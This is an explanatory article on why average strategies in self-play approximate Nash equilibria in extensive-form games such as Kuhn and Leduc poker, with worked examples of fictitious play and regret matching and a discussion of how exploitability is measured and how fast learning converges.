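# The average strategy in self-play: why it approximates equilibrium in extensive-form games, and how neural networks learn it

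## Hidden-information games, equilibrium and exploitability

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself and adjusting its strategy to the results. In games with hidden information, such as poker, the program's current strategy may never settle, but the average of all its strategies so far approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The convergence guarantee of counterfactual regret minimization, the family of algorithms behind the milestones of computer poker in the 2010s, applies to this average. The same is true of fictitious play, a learning procedure from 1951. Much of the research on neural networks for such games therefore deals with how to obtain the average when the game is too big for it to be written down.

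The smallest standard example is Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950. The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of two players pays one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 either checks, adding nothing, or bets one chip. After a bet, player 2 either folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the chip. After a check, player 2 can also check or bet, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot. The winner gains one or two chips from the loser.

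### The game as a tree

An extensive-form game is a game written as a tree of successive moves. In Kuhn poker, chance moves first by dealing the cards, and then the players act. A history is a path from the root to any point in the tree, and it records everything that has happened, including both players' cards. Kuhn poker has 58 histories, and 30 of them are finished games, because each of the six possible deals allows five courses of betting.

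Players see only part of the history. Player 1, holding the Queen and about to act, cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. The two possible histories form one information set, a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets, three cards times two betting situations. In chess or Go, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) notes, each information set contains a single history because everything is public.

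A strategy gives a probability to each action at each information set. These probabilities must be the same for every history in the set, because the player cannot tell the histories apart. In Kuhn poker, a complete strategy for one player is six numbers, one betting or calling probability for each information set.

Kuhn poker also has perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Formally, all the histories in one of a player's information sets contain the same sequence of that player's own earlier information sets and actions. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) stress in *OpenSpiel*, their paper on an open-source library of games and learning algorithms, that convergence guarantees for exact algorithms depend on this property. Perfect recall also matters for averaging, because Kuhn proved in 1953 that under this condition, a player who picks a complete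 plan at random before the game could get the same results against every opponent from a single strategy that randomises afresh at each information set.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against a given opponent. Suppose player 2 chooses between its two actions by a fair coin toss at every decision. With the King, player 1 earns an average of 1.5 chips either by betting or by checking and then calling any bet. With the Queen, betting earns an average of 0.5 and checking earns nothing. With the Jack, betting loses an average of 0.5 and checking loses a full chip. Player 1's best response is therefore to always bet the Queen and Jack, and either bet or check the King, for an average profit of half a chip per game.

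In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum expected payoff. Let $v$ be player 1's expected payoff when both players follow the equilibrium. Player 2 cannot earn more than $-v$ in expectation against player 1's equilibrium strategy, so player 1 earns at least $v$ against any opponent. By the same argument, player 2's equilibrium strategy earns at least $-v$. It follows that every equilibrium of the game has the same $v$, called the value of the game. The argument fails when there are more than two players or when payoffs do not sum to zero.

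The value of Kuhn poker is −1/18 of a chip per game for player 1: going first is a slight handicap. (For this reason, as *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) points out, a negative average for player 1 need not mean weak play.) The game has many equilibria, and one of them is easy to state:

- Player 1 always checks first. Facing a bet, player 1 calls with the King, folds the Jack, and calls with the Queen one time in three.
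- Player 2 always bets or calls with the King. With the Queen, player 2 checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With the Jack, player 2 folds to a bet and, after a check, bluffs one time in three.

A card-by-card calculation like the one above confirms this by showing that no player 2 strategy wins more than 1/18 on average against this player 1, and no player 1 strategy loses less than that against this player 2.

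The odd fractions come from hidden information. Suppose player 1 checks with the Queen and player 2 bets, which player 2 does with every King and a fraction $b$ of Jacks. Calling wins two chips from a Jack and loses two to a King, an average of $(2b-2)/(1+b)$, while folding always loses one chip. The two are equal at $b=1/3$. If player 2 never bluffed, player 1 could fold every Queen and player 2 would win less with the King, and if player 2 always bluffed, player 1 could call every time and win two chips from each Jack. Because player 1 can exploit either habit, player 2 has to mix in equilibrium. Equilibria in hidden-information games usually require mixing, but not always. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player in 3×3 Dark Hex, a small board game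 in which the players cannot see each other's pieces.

The guarantee limits a player's losses but does not ensure the largest possible winnings against a weak opponent. Against the coin-tossing player 2, player 1's equilibrium strategy earns 1/18 of a chip per game, while the best response earns 1/2.

### Exploitability and its units

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Write $u_i(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff when the players use strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Each player has some gain available from switching to a best response:

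$$\delta_1=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)-u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),\qquad \delta_2=\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')-u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

Neither gain can be negative, and both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum NashConv. In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2').$$

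Some papers use "exploitability" for half the sum of what each player would earn on average by best-responding to the other's strategy. In Kuhn poker, if both players choose each action with probability 1/2, player 1's best response earns 1/2 and player 2's earns 5/12. The sum is 11/12, about 0.917, so the exploitability is about 0.458.

Halving the sum suits a match in which the players swap seats, because the advantage of a seat then cancels out. The halved figure is what a worst-case opponent wins per game, on average, when playing each seat half the time. The full sum is more convenient in proofs. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, so the strategies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium by definition. If only the halved figure is known to be at most $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens to a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

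Many authors use "exploitability" for either the sum or half of it. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) uses the sum, but gives a halved figure in a footnote about a smaller game. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) also uses the sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (Walton and Lisy, 2021) re-runs a range of published algorithms and uses the halved figure because the original papers mixed the two. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum in their main text, but the formula they give for their software does not divide by two.

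The definition in Heinrich and Silver's *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) is the hardest to interpret. They define exploitability as the "expected average payoff" of the best responses, which suggests half the sum of the two players' gains. But they also say that an exploitability of $2\delta$ gives a $\delta$-Nash equilibrium. That fits the full sum better, though it holds for the sum only if both players have equal gains. Brown and colleagues compare their own halved figure with Heinrich and Silver's, so they evidently read it as half the sum. That reading is probably right, but the factor of two remains uncertain.

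Papers also report exploitability in different units. Steinberger uses milli-antes per game (mA/g), or thousandths of an ante. Poker researchers more often use milli-big-blinds per game or per hand (mbb/g, mbb/h), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand of Texas hold'em. Kuhn poker and the next game up, Leduc poker, have no blinds, and for both *Student of Games* (2021) takes one mbb to be a thousandth of a chip, which makes it the same as a milli-ante. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) reports a fraction of the pot, which can't be converted to the other units by a fixed factor.

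| Source | Measure | Unit | Two coin-tossers in Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues, NashConv | sum | chips | 0.917 |
| Walton and Lisy; Rudolph and colleagues, main text | half | chips or game points | 0.458 |
| Heinrich and Silver | probably half | chips | 0.458 |
| Steinberger | sum | mA/g | 917 |
| Brown and colleagues | sum | mbb/g | 917, with a chip as the big blind |

For scale, a hold'em player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h on average, because folding loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. Heinrich and Silver put the win rate of expert humans in online high-stakes games at 40 to 60 mbb/h, while Steinberger calls 10 mbb/g a good margin between humans. These win rates are measured against particular opponents, whereas exploitability is the loss to the opponent who plays best against the strategy. A program can therefore beat every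 available opponent and still be highly exploitable if none of them finds its weakness.

Computing exploitability exactly requires the strategy at every information set. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the usual routine for a neural network, which is to query the network at each information set, record the probabilities, then work backwards through the full game tree to find each player's best response. In large games this takes a lot of computation or is infeasible, so researchers play programs against each other instead. The results can mislead, because with hidden information program A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A.

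### Four test games

Leduc poker has six cards, two each of three ranks. Each player antes one chip and receives a private card. The players bet, see one public card, then bet again. Bets and raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two per round, so a player can lose up to 13 chips. A private card that pairs the public card wins. Otherwise the higher rank wins, and equal ranks split the pot.

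Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a poker game for two players ("heads-up") with fixed bet sizes ("limit"). Each player gets two private cards from a 52-card deck. There are four betting rounds, with three public cards dealt after the first round and one more after each of the next two, and the best five-card hand wins. In the version that Brown and colleagues use, the blinds are \$50 and \$100, and raises are \$100 in the first two rounds and \$200 in the last two. Flop hold'em is the same game, but it ends after the second betting round.

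*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists the sizes of the three smaller games, and Johanson (2013) calculated the size of limit hold'em in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*.

| Game | Histories | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 12 |
| Leduc poker | 9,457 | 936 |
| Flop hold'em | 4.327 × 10¹² | 1.455 × 10⁹ |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | 3.162 × 10¹⁷ | 3.194 × 10¹⁴ |

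The number of information sets depends on which ones are treated as different. The figure of 936 for Leduc counts all six cards separately, with 36 information sets in the first round and 900 in the second. Suits never matter in Leduc, so information sets that differ only in suit can be merged. This leaves 144 per player, the figure given in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026), or 288 in all. The same kind of merging reduces limit hold'em to 1.380 × 10¹³ information sets with no loss of strategic content.

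### From tables to networks

A strategy for Leduc poker fits in a table with 936 rows. For limit hold'em, Johanson estimated that a table with one byte per entry would take up 33 terabytes, even after merging hands that differ only by a swap of suits.

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, called parameters, than the table has rows. The network that Brown and colleagues trained for flop hold'em has 98,948 parameters for more than a billion information sets. Because similar situations share parameters, the network can give sensible answers in situations it was not trained on, but all its answers are approximate.

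Supervised learning is the standard way to set those parameters. The learner gets examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, and adjusts the parameters step by step until its outputs are close to the desired ones.

A classification network assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of categories. If the same input appears in the data with different categories, the network does best by matching their frequencies. A classifier trained on records of the form "in this information set, the player did this" therefore learns a mixed strategy. If the records for some hand contain two calls for every fold, it should call with probability 2/3.

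### Self-play and the choice of a final strategy

Self-play produces a sequence of strategy pairs, $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots,\sigma^T$. At each step the learner plays against itself, or computes what such play would yield, and shifts each player's strategy towards whatever would have done better. Heinrich and Silver describe a Nash equilibrium as a fixed point of this process, because once both strategies are best responses to each other, neither player can do better by changing strategy. But the process may not reach one. Steinberger notes that in the basic form of counterfactual regret minimization the current strategy typically does not converge, and in many simple games it circles the equilibrium indefinitely.

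The latest strategy in the sequence may be a poor choice for final play, even though it is already in memory and has had the most training, because a learner that cycles may stop at a bad point. One could instead measure the exploitability of every strategy and keep the least exploitable, but each measurement is a major computation in a game the size of limit hold'em, and nothing guarantees that any single strategy in the sequence is good.

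The average strategy plays as if the program picked one of its past strategies at random before each game and used it throughout. By Kuhn's theorem, a single strategy can play this way, but finding it takes more than averaging the probabilities at each information set, because a past strategy that rarely reached an information set should count for little there. Keeping only the latest network loses this average, so a program must also store its past strategies or train a second network to imitate them as it learns, unless its learning rule can be changed to make the latest strategy safe to play.

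## Matching pennies, where the average settles and current play does not

Matching pennies is simple enough that you can work through a whole run of self-play on paper. Two players choose Heads or Tails at the same time. If the choices match, player 1 wins a point from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins a point from player 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose Heads with probability 1/2, and the value of the game is zero. Each player has a single information set, so a player's average strategy is their average probability of choosing Heads over the rounds so far.

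### Sixteen rounds of fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player plays a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. In this example, both players start on Heads and break ties in favour of Heads.

Player 1 wins round 1. In round 2, player 1 expects Heads again and stays, while player 2, also expecting Heads, switches to Tails and wins. Player 2's record is now one Heads and one Tails. Player 1 breaks the tie towards Heads and loses round 3 as well. After round 3, Tails outnumber Heads in player 2's record, so player 1 switches. Play continues in runs during which neither player switches, each one round longer than the last.

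| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner | Player 1's Heads share at the end | Player 2's Heads share at the end | Summed exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | player 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 2.000 |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | player 2 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 1.333 |
| 4–6 | Tails | Tails | player 1 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 0.667 |
| 7–10 | Tails | Heads | player 2 | 3/10 | 5/10 | 0.400 |
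| 11–15 | Heads | Heads | player 1 | 8/15 | 10/15 | 0.400 |
| 16–21 | Heads | Tails | player 2 | 14/21 | 10/21 | 0.381 |
| 22–28 | Tails | Tails | player 1 | 14/28 | 10/28 | 0.286 |
| 29–36 | Tails | Heads | player 2 | 14/36 | 18/36 | 0.222 |

After 16 rounds, player 1 has played Heads 9/16 of the time and player 2 has played it 10/16 of the time. Player 1's best response to player 2's average is Heads, which earns 10/16 − 6/16 = 0.25 per round. Player 2's best response to player 1's average is Tails, which earns 9/16 − 7/16 = 0.125. The summed exploitability of the two averages is therefore 0.375. The summed exploitability of the players' actual moves is 2 in every round, because each player could win a full point if they knew the opponent's move.

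The table also shows how fast the averages improve. A player's lead is the surplus of Heads over Tails in that player's record. The summed exploitability after $t$ rounds is the sum of the two leads' absolute values, divided by $t$. Within a run, one lead shrinks by a point each round while the other grows by a point, so this sum stays constant. It rises, by 2, only when a player breaks a tie in favour of the choice that is about to become wrong, which happens twice in every four runs. After $n$ runs the sum is therefore about $n$, while the number of rounds is $1+2+\dots+n$, about $n^2/2$, so the summed exploitability falls roughly as $\sqrt{2/t}$. By round 10,000 it is near 0.014, and a player repeats the same move for well over a hundred rounds at a time.

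Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, write the same procedure as an update of the average itself:

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,x_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(\text{best response to the opponent's average}).$$

Each best response is all Heads or all Tails, but the average moves towards it by a smaller step each time. As long as the best responses stay the same, each step reduces exploitability by a fraction exactly equal to the step size. This is a more general form of the result that the total of the leads stays fixed.

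A neural network learns this game much more slowly than a table of counts. In *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), ordinary fictitious play needed about 200 iterations on matching pennies, while a version that learns both the best response and the average with networks needed more than 3,000.

### Regret matching on the same game

In regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the player's actual strategy did. The next strategy plays each action in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. With totals of 3 for Heads and 1 for Tails, the player chooses Heads with probability 3/4. When no total is positive, the player can use any strategy, and the example below plays Heads with probability 1/2.

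If both players start at 1/2, they are already at the equilibrium and every regret stays at zero, so both start on Heads again. Here the players update on expected payoffs, so the table involves no coin tosses.

| Round | Player 1's regrets (Heads, Tails) before the round | Player 1 plays Heads with probability | Player 2's regrets (Heads, Tails) before the round | Player 2 plays Heads with probability |
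|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 (by choice) | 0, 0 | 1 (by choice) |
| 2 | 0, −2 | 1/2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | 1/2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −3, 1 | 0 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| 6 | −5, 1 | 0 | 2, 2 | 1/2 |
| 7 | −5, 1 | 0 | 3, 1 | 3/4 |
| 8 | −4, 1 | 0 | 3.5, −0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −2, 1 | 0 | 3.5, −2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 0 | 3.5, −4.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 3.5, −6.5 | 1 |

The strategies pass through mixtures but follow the same cycle as in fictitious play. By round 14 both players are back on Heads, and the summed exploitability of their strategies is 2, as in round 1. The average strategies over the 14 rounds have a summed exploitability of 0.44.

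Regret matching limits a player's regret whatever the opponent does, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let $R$ be the vector of regret totals before a round, $R_+$ the same vector with negative entries set to zero, and $r$ the regrets that the round itself adds. The player's payoff is the average of the action payoffs weighted in proportion to $R_+$, so the gains and losses in $r$, weighted the same way, cancel: $R_+\cdot r=0$. The new regrets arrive at a right angle to the old ones, and by Pythagoras

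$$\lVert (R+r)_+\rVert^2\le\lVert R_+ + r\rVert^2=\lVert R_+\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

In matching pennies $\lVert r\rVert$ is never more than 2, so after $T$ rounds no regret total can exceed $2\sqrt T$, and the average regret per round is at most $2/\sqrt T$. In larger games the constant grows with the number of actions and the size of the payoffs, but the bound on average regret still shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$.

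### From low regret to an equilibrium

If both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023), Cai, Farina and colleagues call this a folk theorem and trace it to a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

Let $u$ be player 1's payoff, so that player 2 receives $-u$. Over $T$ rounds the players use strategies $\sigma_1^t$ and $\sigma_2^t$, with averages $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$. Let $\bar u$ be the average payoff player 1 actually received. Player 1's average regret is

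$$r_1=\max_a\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,\sigma_2^t)-\bar u=\max_a u(a,\bar\sigma_2)-\bar u .$$

The second equality uses linearity: the average payoff of a fixed action against many strategies equals its payoff against their average. In the same way, player 2's average regret is

$$r_2=\bar u-\min_b u(\bar\sigma_1,b).$$

Here $\bar u$ has the opposite sign because the game is zero-sum. Adding the two lines removes it:

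$$r_1+r_2=\max_a u(a,\bar\sigma_2)-\min_b u(\bar\sigma_1,b)=\mathrm{NashConv}(\bar\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2).$$

If both average regrets are at most $e$, the summed exploitability is at most $2e$, so the averages form a $2e$-equilibrium.

We can check the 0.375 found above against the sixteen rounds of fictitious play. Player 1 won nine rounds and lost seven, a profit of 2, but would have earned 4 by playing Heads every round, so its regret is 2. Player 2 lost 2 points but would have earned 2 by playing Tails every round, so its regret is 4. The regrets sum to 6, and dividing by the 16 rounds gives 0.375.

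The proof constrains only totals over rounds. Reordering the rounds changes neither the regrets nor the averages, so the theorem gives the same guarantee whether a run ends near equilibrium or far from it. The argument also holds in game trees, because a player who draws one past strategy at random for each game gets an expected payoff equal to the average of those strategies' payoffs. In a tree, counterfactual regret minimization keeps regret low without listing every complete plan by tracking separate totals at each information set.

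### The average as input and as output

This theorem does not directly prove that fictitious play converges. A player who best responds to past frequencies chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far, a rule known in online learning as follow-the-leader. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) point out in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that this rule has no regret guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. Matching pennies shows why. Suppose player 1 follows the leader, breaking ties in favor of Heads, and player 2 alternates Tails, Heads, Tails, Heads. In round 1, player 1 plays Heads against Tails and loses. Tails now leads, so in round 2 player 1 plays Tails against Heads and loses again. The totals are then tied, so player 1 returns to Heads and the pattern repeats. Player 1 loses every round, while always playing Heads or always playing Tails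 would have broken even over each pair of rounds, so the average regret never falls below 1.

When both players use the rule, this failure does not happen, because neither player faces an opponent who alternates in the way that causes it. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Since follow-the-leader never has negative regret, the identity above implies that both players' average regrets also go to zero. Low regret is therefore a consequence of convergence in fictitious play, whereas regret matching converges because its regret is low.

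The two families also use the average differently. In fictitious play, each player chooses its next move in response to the opponent's average strategy. A regret matcher updates its regret totals each round using the opponent's current strategy. The average of its own strategies is only an output, so deleting it halfway through would not change any later move.

In a two-by-two game, the difference between how fictitious play and regret matching use the average is partly a matter of bookkeeping. A fictitious player could keep payoff totals instead of frequencies and never compute an average, and a regret matcher's totals already contain everything that matters about the opponent's average. The difference matters more when a program can only approximate the average. In fictitious play, an error in the average distorts the next best response, which then enters the next average, whereas in a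 regret method the error affects only the strategy the program returns at the end.

### How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson's proof is an induction that removes one row or column of the payoff table at a time. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note that unrolling the induction shows that the summed exploitability after $t$ rounds is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the players' numbers of actions. For matching pennies the bound is $t^{-1/2}$, which agrees with the hand calculation. With ten actions each it is $t^{-1/18}$, which, ignoring constants, falls to 0.1 only after $10^{18}$ rounds.

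In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game. There was good reason to believe this, because regret-minimizing algorithms reach that rate, including a variant of follow-the-leader that adds random noise to the totals. The exploitability also falls as $1/t$ in a continuous-time version of fictitious play, where players adjust without discrete rounds.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows ties between best responses to be broken in any way. Their game is matching pennies with $n$ choices, where player 1 wins a point if the choices agree and nothing otherwise. With ties broken in the worst way, the exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/n}$. With three choices, each cycle starts when player 1 has made each choice equally often. Player 1 then repeats choice 3 while player 2 plays choices 1 and 2, until player 2 has also made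 each choice equally often. Next, both players go through a slow stretch of the two-choice game on choices 1 and 2, until player 1's counts are equal again. Each cycle adds the exploitability of the two-choice game to that of the three-choice game.

The construction needs an adversary who changes how ties are broken during play. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed that a fixed order of preference among tied actions restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate on the same game, and on every game where player 1's payoff table is positive on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. They thought this weaker conjecture, with ties broken in a fixed order, was probably true.

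*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproves Karlin's conjecture that exploitability in fictitious play falls at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. It gives a game with ten actions per player in which exploitability falls as $t^{-1/3}$ and no ties occur after the first round. The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play produces runs of length 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Play stays in one copy for about $t^{2/3}$ rounds before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies undo the progress, as if fictitious play had started again at each visit.

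Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this to every exponent $1/k$ in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026). For each whole number $k\ge2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which exploitability falls as $t^{-1/k}$ and every best response after a prescribed first move is unique. Eleven actions give $t^{-1/3}$ and 76 give $t^{-1/8}$. No single power of $t$ therefore bounds the rate for all games, even without ties. They formalized the proof in the proof checker Lean. It is still unknown whether convergence in games with $n$ actions can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows, about $t^{-1/(2n)}$, because the new examples reach only about $t^{-1/\sqrt n}$. There is also no general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds.

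These slow games are carefully constructed, and Daskalakis and Pan's simulations on random payoff tables were consistent with $t^{-1/2}$. Regret matching still has the better worst-case guarantee, because its $1/\sqrt T$ rate holds in every game. Convergence is slow partly because the step is fixed at $1/(t+1)$. Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose each step to minimize exploitability, subject to a small minimum step size, and prove a rate of $1/T$ with a constant that depends on the game.

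Robinson's theorem also allows the average itself to keep moving. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games with many equilibria. Suppose player 2 in Daskalakis and Pan's two-choice game has a third option that pays player 1 a flat 1/4. Any Heads share between 1/4 and 3/4 is now an equilibrium strategy for player 1. While player 2 takes the flat option, player 1's choices don't affect the payoff, so player 1 can keep playing Heads until the share passes 3/4. Player 2 then exploits this by playing Tails, player 1 eventually switches to Tails, and the share falls again. Moon proves that in games of this kind, no tie-breaking rule makes player 1's average settle at one point if it starts outside the equilibrium set, although the exploitability still goes to zero.

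### Why the current strategy keeps moving

The cycling in both worked examples also occurs in a much wider class of learning rules. Follow-the-regularized-leader, a common modification of follow-the-leader, maximizes total past payoff minus a penalty for extreme strategies. This family includes gradient descent and multiplicative weights. The latter multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\varepsilon\cdot\text{payoff})$ and rescales. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, in any zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, the continuous-time versions of these rules return arbitrarily close to almost every starting point infinitely often. The players' average regret still falls as $1/t$, even though their current strategies never settle.

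For multiplicative weights in matching pennies the reason fits in a few lines. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of Heads, and set $a=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Both are zero at the equilibrium, and $2p-1=\tanh a$. One round of the rule becomes

$$a\leftarrow a+\varepsilon\tanh b,\qquad b\leftarrow b-\varepsilon\tanh a .$$

We can measure distance from equilibrium by $H=\ln\cosh a+\ln\cosh b$. Its gradient, $(\tanh a,\tanh b)$, is perpendicular to the step. With infinitely small steps, $H$ therefore stays constant and the players move around a closed loop forever. With finite steps, each move leaves the loop along its tangent and, because $H$ is strictly convex, always ends farther out, so the strategies spiral away from the equilibrium.

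Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights with a constant step moves towards the boundary, where at least one probability is close to zero, in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions, unless it starts at an equilibrium. If that equilibrium is unique and the step is small, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall towards zero and recover. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently reached the same conclusion for other regularizers and for some decreasing steps, so shrinking the step does not by itself prevent this.

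With a constant step $\varepsilon$, the usual analysis bounds the average regret only by a multiple of $\varepsilon$, so it puts the average strategies near the equilibrium without proving that they converge. The standard remedy is a step that shrinks with the length of the run. For two-by-two games, Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) that gradient descent has vanishing average regret even with a fixed step. Their proof relies on the divergence of the current strategies.

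Regret matching has no step size to tune, but its current strategy has the same problem. In numerical experiments, Cai and colleagues ran regret matching+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every round, on a three-by-three game with a unique equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds, the summed exploitability of the current strategies was still around 0.1. Two common modifications, updating the players in turn and predicting the next payoff, each failed in the same way, but worked well together on this game. Cai and colleagues also proved that regret matching+ converges when each player's equilibrium strategy is the only best response to the other's, a condition that excludes any game where equilibrium play must mix. *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) proves that counterfactual regret minimization fails to converge in its current strategy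 with either version of regret matching at its information sets. Some recent variants do converge, and *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) analyses one of them for games given as a payoff table.

### More players and other payoffs

Outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret does not guarantee that the players' average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day. A driver who goes while the other stops gains 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each loses 10. If they take turns going, each earns 0.5 a day on average. Always stopping would have earned 0 and always going would have lost 4.5 a day, so neither driver has any regret. Yet each driver's average strategy is to go half the time, and if both followed it independently, they would crash on a quarter of days and each lose 2.25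 a day on average. Either could then gain 2.25 a day by always stopping, so the average strategies are far from an equilibrium.

In the proof, $\bar u$ was the average payoff from the strategies the players used against each other in each round. It cancelled because one player's gain was the other's loss. The drivers' payoffs don't cancel, and the drivers can't earn the 0.5 they get from taking turns if each independently plays their average strategy.

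Linearity also fails with three players, even if the payoffs sum to zero. Suppose player 1 must guess whether players 2 and 3 will choose the same side of a coin, and they alternate between both choosing Heads and both choosing Tails. Guessing "same" is always right against their actual play, but right only half the time against their two average strategies, sampled independently. The payoff is linear in each opponent's strategy when the other's is fixed, but not in both together, so averaging each strategy separately loses the correlation between their choices.

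Low regret still guarantees that the joint record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over combinations of actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The drivers' turn-taking is one such equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, separating such a distribution into one strategy per player always gives a Nash equilibrium. In other games the condition can be very weak. They cite a result by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which a player could replace with something better whatever the others do.

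Moon lists several classes of games beyond the zero-sum case where the averages of fictitious play converge, among them games in which all players share the same interests. But in the 1960s Lloyd Shapley constructed a game with two players and three actions each in which the averages do not converge. In both Shapley's game and matching pennies, play moves in runs that get longer. In matching pennies each run is one round longer than the last and makes up a shrinking share of the record, so the average settles. In Shapley's game the runs grow by a constant factor, so each new run is long enough to move the average again, and the averages cycle forever along with the play.

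## Extensive-form fictitious play and averaging from samples (2015)

In matching pennies, a player's average strategy is the average of their past probabilities of playing heads. In a game tree, averaging the probabilities at each information set separately gives the wrong strategy, because a player's early choices affect which later information sets they reach.

Suppose a player first chooses whether to enter or stay out and, after entering, chooses between actions *a* and *b*. Past strategy 1 enters with probability 0.9 and then always plays *a*. Past strategy 2 enters with probability 0.1 and then always plays *b*. To play the average strategy, the player tosses a fair coin before each game to choose between the two.

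| | Enter, then *a* | Enter, then *b* | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past strategy 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Past strategy 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Separate averages at each information set | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The player enters equally often in the last two rows, but the separate averages play "enter, then *b*" five times as often as they should. A player who has entered is nine times as likely to be using strategy 1 as strategy 2, so the correct average plays *a* with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 after entering.

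The mistake changes payoffs. Suppose "enter, then *a*" earns 1, "enter, then *b*" loses 1 and staying out earns 0. The two past strategies then earn 0.9 and −0.1, an average of 0.4. The mixture also earns 0.4, but the separate averages earn 0. The proof that low regret leads to equilibrium requires the average strategy to earn what the past strategies earned on average, so it does not apply to the separate averages.

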